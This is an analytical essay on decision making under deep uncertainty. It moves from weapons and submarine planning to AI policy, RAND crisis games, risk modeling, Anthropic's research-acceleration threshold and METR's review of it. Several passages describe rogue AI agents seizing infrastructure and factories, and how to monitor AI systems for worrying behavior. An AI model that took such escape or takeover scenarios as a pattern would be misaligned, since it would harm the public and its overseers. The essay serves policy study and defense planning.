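Paul Davis, who reviewed two decades of this work for RAND in 2012, argued that hedging against uncertainty is worth more than the last bit of fine-tuning for the expected case. He wanted officials to demand strategies that hedge, instead of accepting a best estimate with a list of assumptions.

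*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) offers a reason why defense planners may not consider a wider range of futures. The armed services and defense offices negotiate a common set of scenarios, and afterwards nobody wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might make one service's programs look bad. Planning then ignores uncertainties outside the agreed set. This is a form of "agree on assumptions" analysis in which budgets are at stake, so an analyst who proposes thousands more futures both adds work and threatens a political agreement.

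The Air Force asked RAND which methods would best guide its long-term investments. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) favored RDM, RAND's own method. Their workshop with Air Force staff is more informative because it also identified obstacles. Participants doubted that suitable models were available or detailed enough, and worried about having enough trained people. Leftwich and colleagues therefore recommended a first test that would be mostly qualitative and take 8 to 12 months. They noted that models covering emerging technologies such as AI, quantum computing and hypersonic weapons might not exist. Without a simulation, such a test would be closer to Assumption-Based Planning than to the analysis of the Colorado.

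Recent Australian work uses simulations, but on a narrower problem. *Exploratory modelling and analysis to support decision making under deep uncertainty* (2024) looked for the conditions in which a naval resource plan that was optimal under fixed assumptions still performed reasonably well. *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) studied a hypothetical case based on Australia's plan to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. In this case, the navy has to recruit and promote enough sailors and officers without paying for too many. The main uncertainties are how many people leave and how late the submarines arrive.

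Turan and colleagues compared two ways of finding a strategy. The first searched for the strategies that did best under best-estimate conditions, found 28 candidates, and tested them in 20,000 scenarios. The second included several scenarios in the search itself, looking directly for strategies that do well in bad conditions. It found more robust strategies but needed about ten times as much computing. RDM can only test the candidates it is given, so if they were all designed for the expected future, even the most robust may be fragile.

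Turan and colleagues judge a strategy partly by its 10th-percentile result, which is the number of available submarines it exceeds in 90% of the scenarios. This score depends on the ranges chosen for delays and departures. All the scenarios use the same model, which includes no opponent. A strategy fails if it provides fewer than five available submarines on average, regardless of what other countries build.

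### Opponents who respond to the plan

Water analysts can test every plan against the same futures, because building a desalination plant does not make it rain less. An enemy's actions may depend on the plan. The formula for expected loss then becomes

EL(s) = Σ p(f | s) × L(s, f),

where p(f | s) is the probability of future f if the planner chooses strategy s. Before, the probability was the same for every strategy.

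Suppose an air force can rely mostly on Weapon 1 or buy a balanced mix, and its campaign would take the following number of days.

| Purchase | Enemy does not jam Weapon 1 | Enemy jams it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Weapon 1 | 20 | 40 |
| Balanced mix | 24 | 28 |

If the chance of jamming is 10% whatever the air force buys, the expected times are 22 days for the first purchase and 24.4 for the second, so relying on Weapon 1 looks better. But if the enemy buys jammers only when they would delay the campaign by at least ten days, it will buy them against the first purchase, where they add 20 days, but not against the balanced mix, where they add only four. The campaigns then take 40 and 24 days, so the balanced mix is better. An estimate based on past wars might well have been 10%, because the air force did not depend on Weapon 1 in them.

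Brooks and colleagues represented jamming as lower reliability and applied the same reduction to every mix. Their robust mixes can withstand a given amount of jamming, but they did not test them against an enemy who decides how much to jam after seeing what the Air Force has bought. Weapon 1 made up more than half of the three-weapon mix in their original solution, which would have made it an attractive target for jamming.

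Scenario discovery handles opponents who adapt to a plan better than model averaging does. A finding such as "the plan fails if Weapon 1's reliability drops below 70%" holds whether the cause is bad engineering or a clever enemy. The difficulty comes later, when the parties must judge, separately for each plan, how likely that condition is. Model averaging runs into difficulty earlier because it weights models by how well they predicted past data, and those data record how opponents responded to earlier plans.

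Comparing worst cases requires no probabilities. In the table, the worst case is 40 days for the first purchase and 28 for the balanced mix. This method suits an enemy whose only aim is to delay the campaign as much as possible. Real opponents have limited budgets and other goals, so preparing for the worst response everywhere can waste money.

An opponent's response can matter far more than the inputs analysts usually vary. CSBA's *Beyond Precision* (2023), from a Washington defense think tank, describes adversaries who keep American aircraft out of range, spread out their forces and hide them. It puts the price of a common guided bomb at about $34,000 and that of a long-range missile at about $1.25 million. If each of 1,000 targets needs one weapon, having to switch from bombs to missiles raises the cost from $34 million to $1.25 billion. If the enemy also doubles the number of targets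 by dispersing, the cost rises to $2.5 billion. Halving a weapon's reliability would only about double the number needed.

Analysts can include the opponent in the simulation as a rule for how it responds to each strategy. In the XLRM table, this would move the opponent's behavior from the uncertainties to the relationships. But nobody knows the right rule, so this adds a new structural uncertainty. The opponent might respond at once, take ten years or misread the plan, and analysts would have to simulate each case. A red team can think of responses that no rule contains, but it cannot play thousands of games. It makes sense to use both, with the red team proposing responses and the simulation testing strategies against them. DECIDE Workshop's *Enhancing National Security and Resilience Through Computational Decision Support* (2025) lists methods for deep uncertainty with "strategic but idiosyncratic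 agents" among its planning applications, which shows interest in the problem but not that anyone has solved it.

Some of the ways adversaries respond to weapons purchases help the planner. The question in Brookings' title is whether low stocks invite aggression. If they do, large stocks prevent some wars and help win others, so a simulation that samples wars independently of stock levels will undervalue fast replenishment.

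Adaptive strategies have a further weakness against an opponent who knows the triggers. A rival government can keep its forces just below a known threshold, or cross it cheaply to make the other side spend money, whereas Lake Mead's water level does not respond strategically to a trigger at 1,040 feet. Scenario discovery also produces a short description of how to defeat the plan, which is a reason to keep the results secret. But RDM relies on people with different views examining those results together, and Leftwich and colleagues warned that too much secrecy would exclude analysts and decision-makers needed for the process.

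## Early attempts to apply these methods to AI policy

Air Force staff doubted that RDM could help with emerging technologies because there might be no suitable model of them, and the same doubt applies to AI policy. Ziosi and colleagues list RDM among the techniques that an AI developer could use to choose between deploying, delaying and restricting a system. They add that the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, "remains largely untested". This applies to the other techniques they list too, such as cost-benefit analysis and decision trees, but their evidence that RDM works comes from climate and disaster planning.

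There is little sign that this has changed since they wrote in April 2026. That year, a supporter of RDM who proposed building such simulations for AI think tanks knew of nobody already doing so. A little-noticed study, or one that a government has not released, could still exist.

AI policy work has pursued some of RDM's aims without using the full procedure. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven economic policies partly by how durable they would be across scenarios.

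### What a full study would need

Supporters of RDM have used online forums to sketch a full study. Their main suggestions fit into an XLRM table like the one for the Inland Empire.

| Part | AI policy |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | How suddenly AI improves; how much progress depends on hardware; how much computing power human-level AI needs; how fast company spending grows; how many secret laboratories exist; how willing the public is to push back |
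| L: levers | Monitor the chip supply chain; require chips to save occasional snapshots of the models they run; license or audit developers; fund safety research; improve security at AI companies; negotiate treaties |
| R: relationships | A simulation of how companies, regulators, the public and perhaps AI systems respond to one another |
| M: measures | Harm from AI systems; fairness; public trust; cost of compliance; speed of progress; international cooperation |

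The simulation would be an agent-based model, in which each company, regulator or group of citizens follows its own rules and their interactions produce the overall outcome. A company might speed up whenever a rival is ahead, and a regulator might tighten its requirements after an accident.

Once analysts had found the futures in which policies do badly, an algorithm would search for combinations of levers that do better in those futures. It would keep a policy only if no other policy did better on one measure without doing worse on another. Analysts would then retest the remaining policies in tens of thousands of futures. People with different priorities could choose from the resulting set of trade-offs.

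Supporters of agent-based models prefer them to standard economic models, which often assume that markets reach equilibrium and that people foresee the future. Neither assumption suits a sudden jump in AI abilities. But an agent-based model needs a rule for every agent, and there is little data for estimating those rules.

The table also wrongly lists the number of secret laboratories as an uncertainty outside the planners' control. Strict licensing could drive more developers into secrecy, so the number depends on the chosen strategy, as the enemy's jammers do in the weapons example. The simulation would therefore have to calculate it.

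Readers compared the proposal with MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), a project to map the arguments about AI risk as a network of connected hypotheses. The MTAIR team planned to add experts' probabilities to the map and then use random draws to estimate quantities such as the chance of a particular catastrophe. One reader first thought RDM would handle deep uncertainty better, but then noticed that MTAIR had much the same goal.

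Both methods could use the same map. Suppose two experts disagree about whether self-improving AI would become far more capable within weeks. A probabilistic study could weight the experts equally and report a single probability of catastrophe. An RDM study would test every policy under each expert's assumptions and look for ones that perform acceptably under both.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

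RAND has taken a quicker approach to AI policy, using people instead of a simulation. In its "Day After" exercises, players face a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, with no preparation, and often play senior US national security officials. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and discuss what to recommend to the President. They then hear how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know and what capabilities and plans they wished they had.

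In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, with 50 players in total, about a third of them current or former government officials. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so players wanted faster ways to trace an attack.

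They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The label is slightly overstated, because isolating a data center that turned out to be safe would still do harm.

According to RAND's Girven, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Others have adopted the same or a similar format. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. AI companies are also running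 scenarios about a runaway AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

Players often disagree about structure. In the Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion program to build AGI within a year, and a US company claims to have it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. In other players' models, the causal link between building AGI first and gaining a lasting advantage was missing or weaker.

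When players agree, the script may be part of the reason. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, which could overwhelm existing safety nets. Because the games were about disruption from the start, these warnings are weak evidence that such displacement will happen. They are better evidence about the safety nets, because many players had relevant experience in government and business. Players' proposals in a biological scenario are useful for the same reason. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities they proposed.

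### Why a few written scenarios are not scenario discovery

A Day After exercise does not produce the data that scenario discovery needs. Each group makes up its own plan, nobody scores the result, and every run of a scenario presents almost the same future. Four runs of Robot Insurgency show how four groups respond to a rogue AI, but since every run includes one, they cannot show whether a rogue AI causes a plan to fail.

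Nine scenarios also cover few of the possible futures. Ten uncertainties with only two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and nine is less than 1% of them. Playing the same nine scenarios another hundred times would collect more opinions without covering any more combinations.

In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues describe a single path in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project published it as a recommendation, with supplements on the plan's assumptions and on rival plans. The supplements would be a good starting point for Assumption-Based Planning. But a story in which the plan works, however detailed, is not enough to identify the conditions in which it would fail.

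Smith and colleagues point out that games based on written scenarios suit problems in which the important factors and their relationships are still unknown, whereas a simulation requires someone to specify those relationships first. The Robot Insurgency games suggest, for example, that a model of an AI crisis should include the time it takes to trace an attack, because many other decisions depend on it. Players can also respond in ways that no programmer thought of, as a military red team might. It would make sense to hold games first and use the results to build a simulation.

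### Structure in recent risk models

Researchers who put numbers on AI risk have also started to pay more attention to the structure of their models. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modeling as mapping the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. It recommends tools from older industries, such as event trees, which branch forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which work backward from a harm to its causes.

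They object that most published estimates for AI measure only what a model can do. For example, a test of whether an AI can write malware leaves out who would use it, against whom, and how well the victims could defend themselves. They also note that these estimates tend to overlook dependencies between steps, the same problem that Bates's shuffled survey answers had.

Ziosi and colleagues say risk modeling for frontier AI is still at an early stage, but they describe several attempts. In one framework, by Murray and colleagues, analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then use AI test scores to help estimate how much AI changes each step. Researchers have applied the framework to nine cybersecurity risks. It produces a chain like Carlsmith's but starts from the risk without AI, for which there is some data.

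The structure still matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a criminal gang attacks 1,000 companies a year, gets into 10% of them, and collects a ransom from 20% of those, for a total of 20 ransoms. AI lets it attack 2,000 companies and get into 15%, which raises the total to 60. But if the companies also use AI and limit break-ins to 5%, the total falls back to 20. A model that left out the companies' response would show the risk tripling, however careful its other estimates were.

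Touzet and colleagues also argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. This objection counts against scenario discovery used alone, but less against RDM as a whole, where people judge probabilities at a later stage, as Bloom did for the Colorado River. The better approach probably depends on the risk. Analysts have records of ransom attacks, so they can reasonably start with estimates. They have no such records for a loss of control over AI, so it makes more sense to find out first which conditions matter.

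Touzet and colleagues outline one arrangement in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a limit set in advance. Developers would then have a reason to prefer a model structure that produces a low risk estimate. Auditors who checked only the inputs would miss this, so they would also need to try other structures. Touzet and colleagues point out that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They want the same for AI, but current systems are too opaque for strong guarantees.

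### Catastrophes that nobody has imagined

A causal map can include only events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from AI. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes moving events from the third group to the second by having one team write detailed stories of disasters, and then having a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each.

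The federal terrorism insurance program that RAND studied in 2007 provides a precedent. In 2024 the program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which disasters occur at random and each causes a random loss. If r is the average number of disasters a year and Z is the loss from one of them,

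expected loss per year = r × E[Z].

Suppose past AI accidents cost $10 billion each and happened once every ten years, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The writers then describe a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and the underwriters expect one every 200 years. That adds $5 billion a year, so an estimate based only on past accidents would miss five-sixths of the total.

The new figure is only as accurate as the underwriters' guess. If they had guessed once in 2,000 years, the story would have added $0.5 billion. Ord and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which should help if writers tend to believe their own stories. They also expect the process to reduce some fears, because an implausible story may look even less likely once someone spells out each step.

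The proposal would complement RDM well, because a writer might think of an uncertainty that is missing from the analysts' list.

### Plans filed before a crisis

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends RDM as an alternative to planning around contested forecasts, but proposes an institution rather than a simulation. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and don't adequately cover how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed.

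Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a registry of crisis scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts. It could also require a financial bond that an organization would lose if it failed to act as promised.

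For example, an AI company might plan to study a rogue system on a cloud provider's computers, while the cloud provider plans to shut those computers down at once. Comparing the two plans, a form of "agree on decisions" analysis that needs no computer model, would expose the conflict even if the organizations disagreed completely about how likely a rogue system is.

As with any short list, the panel might leave out a scenario in which the plans work badly together, even if they work well together in every scenario in the registry. Companies may also resist filing precise plans because, as Mengesha notes, vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors.

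### The missing simulation

None of this work provides a simulation that the main parties accept as useful, as the water agencies had. The Colorado model is based on the undisputed fact that water entering a reservoir must either leave it or stay there. Modelers can check its results against decades of records, and the seven states helped review it.

Nobody knows how much a licensing law would slow an AI company down, or whether a rival government would respond to a treaty by joining it or by hiding its work. A simulation can estimate how much a treaty reduces the risk of catastrophe only if it includes a rule connecting the two. That rule is largely what people disagree about, so the output would mostly reflect the modeler's opinion. Existing simulations such as the AI Futures Model could supply the timing of AI progress, but they were designed to forecast dates, not to compare laws.

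The states accepted the Colorado model even though it had a known error. It did not end their dispute, but it let them argue about the same results. If critics of an AI policy rejected the simulation behind it, RDM would only move the argument from forecasts to the simulation's code.

Bankes's argument for using many small models partly addresses this problem, because people who favor different models can all support a policy that works in each of them. The models can be very simple.

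Suppose a government wants to be able to disconnect infected machines quickly, as the Robot Insurgency players did. It will start building the system when AI agents reach a certain warning level. The agents become dangerous after their abilities double four more times. The table compares four models of what happens after the warning.

| Growth after the warning | Months until agents are dangerous | System that takes 18 months to build | System that takes 12 months |
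|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 6 months | 24 | Ready | Ready |
| The first takes 6 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the last | 15 | 3 months late | Ready |
| The first takes 6 months, then a new method brings the other three at once | 6 | 12 months late | 6 months late |
| Progress stops after two doublings | Never | Not needed | Not needed |

If the government can cut the building time to 12 months, perhaps by finishing the design in advance, its plan works under both of the first two models, and it does not need to know which is right. Neither version of the plan works if there is a sudden jump, so the government also has to consider starting before the warning. If the system costs $1 billion and being unprepared would cost $50 billion, an early start wastes at most $1 billion and is worthwhile if the chance of a jump is above 2%, provided that the government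 starts early enough to finish in time. The only part of the dispute over growth curves that still affects the decision is whether that chance is above 2%.

The table only restates its assumptions, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. For instance, one of the RDM supporters warns that companies and governments have reasons to keep AI progress secret, so a warning sign may appear only when it is already time to act. If the warning came four months late, the second row would leave 11 months instead of 15, and the 12-month system would no longer be ready in time.

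Small models are most useful for questions like this one, about how long preparations take and how much warning there will be. They are much less useful for choosing between a treaty and a licensing law, because their results would depend almost entirely on how the modeler expected governments and companies to react.

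## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A government that waits for AI to reach a warning level needs a way to tell when it has. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes such a level in its safety policy, defined as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused largely by AI doing the research. In November 2026 the company announced that it had met this threshold, but outside evaluators who had just spent eleven weeks with its internal data were unsure whether the pace had doubled.

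### What the threshold measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is for Anthropic's staff to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

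Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring two successive ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress, and probably easier, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 because the earlier version could have meant either. If the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of research effort times the square root of computing power, doubling effort alone would increase it only 1.4-fold, and doubling it would take four times the effort. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026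 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, the rate of progress may not have doubled.

### What Anthropic does once it meets the threshold

The policy lists the company's plans:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
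- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or AI systems.
- Assess Claude's behavior systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programs.
- Report on all of this publicly, with review by at least one independent outside party.

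GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments.

The list does not include a pause. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not commit to following them alone. Anthropic would therefore spend money and staff time on a false alarm, but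 would probably not lose months of development.

### From "not yet" to "met"

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It said that the staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

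Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

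That seems fair, since no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

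METR published this review on November 5, along with a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how it revised its prospectus. On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had done so. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on the performance of current models.

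One day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company meets the threshold without any particular model crossing it, that requirement may not apply, although the commitments listed above include some outside review in any case. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

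### How METR reached its estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic between August and October and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores grew before and after October 2025. METR could include models that Anthropic never released because it knew when most employees had gained access to them.

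| Analysis | Growth after October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other modeling choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only parameter uncertainty, in this case errors in each model's score. The wider range comes from structural uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

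Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. Growth appears to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But the third model's lead comes from solving a set of hard tasks, and the analyst had to decide how high on the scale to place them. If a lower placement gave the third model a score of 121, the same test results would show almost no acceleration.

METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

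METR's baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, also differs from the ones in Anthropic's policy. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 afterward, a ratio of 1.9. If the fastest three generations without AI help had gained 12 points a year, the ratio would be 1.6. If AI had already contributed one of the 10 points, the pace without AI would have been 9 and the ratio 2.1. The policy requires a doubling against both baselines, so the threshold would not be met. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so even an "observed" doubling depends partly on a model.

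The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its starting level. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

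Under the policy, the threshold also depends on whether the trend is likely to bring further acceleration, which a one-off jump would not do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. METR concluded, more cautiously, that the unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. In a personal reading of METR's report, Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

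This signpost may also become less useful. Anthropic's models already solve most of the tasks in many of its benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, further progress barely raises its score, so the index could miss an acceleration when detecting it matters most.

### What outsiders cannot check

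METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

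Outsiders can dispute the published range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they cannot check why METR settled near 2 rather than 1.3, because its reasons depend partly on the redacted evidence. They also cannot fit a different kind of model to that evidence or look for errors in the analysis, as critics did with AI 2027's published code. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

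METR's independence partly makes up for this. It took no payment from Anthropic, controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose where redactions mattered. But Anthropic could refuse requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Giving the same evidence to a second evaluator would at least show how much the answer depends on who does the analysis, without revealing the data to competitors.

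### Triggers on observed and expected values

A trigger based on observations can go off too late, because measuring a pace takes time. Suppose a company takes the average pace over the past 12 months,

A(t) = (1/12) ∫ g(s) ds, from s = t − 12 to s = t,

where g is the actual pace and t is the time in months. The company acts when A reaches twice the normal rate. The pace was 1 until month 0, and the table shows three ways in which it might then rise.

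| Pace from month 0 | Actual pace reaches 2 | Average reaches 2 | Actual pace by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 2.2 and stays there | Month 0 | Month 10 | 2.2 |
| Doubles every 12 months | Month 12 | Month 18 | 2.8 |
| Doubles every 6 months | Month 6 | Month 11 | 3.7 |

The delay is longest after a single jump, but the pace doesn't increase while the company waits. If the pace doubles every six months, it reaches 3.7 after a delay of only five months, and would then rise to almost 5 during an eleven-week outside assessment. A company that doesn't know which row describes its situation has a good reason to act on expectations. Protective measures also take time to prepare, as they did on the Colorado River. Zinner points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened.

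The case for waiting for observations is that outsiders can at least examine them, whereas an expectation depends on a growth curve that informed people disagree about. Expectations can also be late, as Lifland and colleagues' were in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A trigger based on either forecast would not have gone off in time.

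A company also controls its own forecasts, so it could predict slow progress to avoid expensive duties or fast progress to impress investors. There is no evidence that Anthropic did either, but its forecasts for future models are redacted. Zinner notes that the company has not said publicly which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

Anthropic's threshold uses the words "observe or expect", so it is triggered as soon as either condition holds. This makes a late alarm less likely and a false alarm more likely, which is a sensible trade when the response is mainly better security, record-keeping and review. If the response were to stop training, a false alarm would be far more damaging, and the case for waiting for observations would be stronger.

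The word "expect" is too vague because the policy gives it no probability or time limit. Suppose the extra protections take a year to prepare and cost $100 million, and going without them during a doubling would do $1 billion of harm. Preparation is worthwhile once the chance of a doubling within a year exceeds 10%. Someone who took "expect" to mean "consider more likely than not" would wait until that chance passed 50%. A company could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the probability, the time limit and the forecasting method in advance.

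Anthropic suggests another improvement in the policy itself, which is to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding versions of the same measures. One such threshold might be based on the share of experiments that AI runs without help. Linking that share to the overall pace of progress would still take a model, but a less demanding first response does not require much confidence in that model.

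### State laws that do not depend on a forecast

New York, California and Illinois instead tie legal duties to a developer's size, a date or an incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audit requirement.

| Law | What sets off the duty | Duty | Applies from |
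|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Being a large frontier developer | Publish a safety framework | January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Being a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework | January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | Report it within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
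| Illinois's SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | Have an independent audit every year | 2028 |

California also protects whistleblowers, and New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. The rest of the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027.

A regulator can enforce these duties without deciding whether AI progress has doubled. Revenue is easy to verify, though a company might dispute whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. Companies also cannot rewrite a law the way they can rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

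But the duties are the same whether progress is at its normal pace or four times faster. Incident reports are the clearest case of the timing problem with observed triggers, because something must already have gone wrong before anyone files one.

Fixed rules also contain assumptions about the future. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, in about two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of that computation, and the definition would no longer cover it. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect an AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Even a yearly audit could soon be out of date, since a pace of progress that doubles every six months would quadruple between audits.

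## One AI audit rule judged by each method

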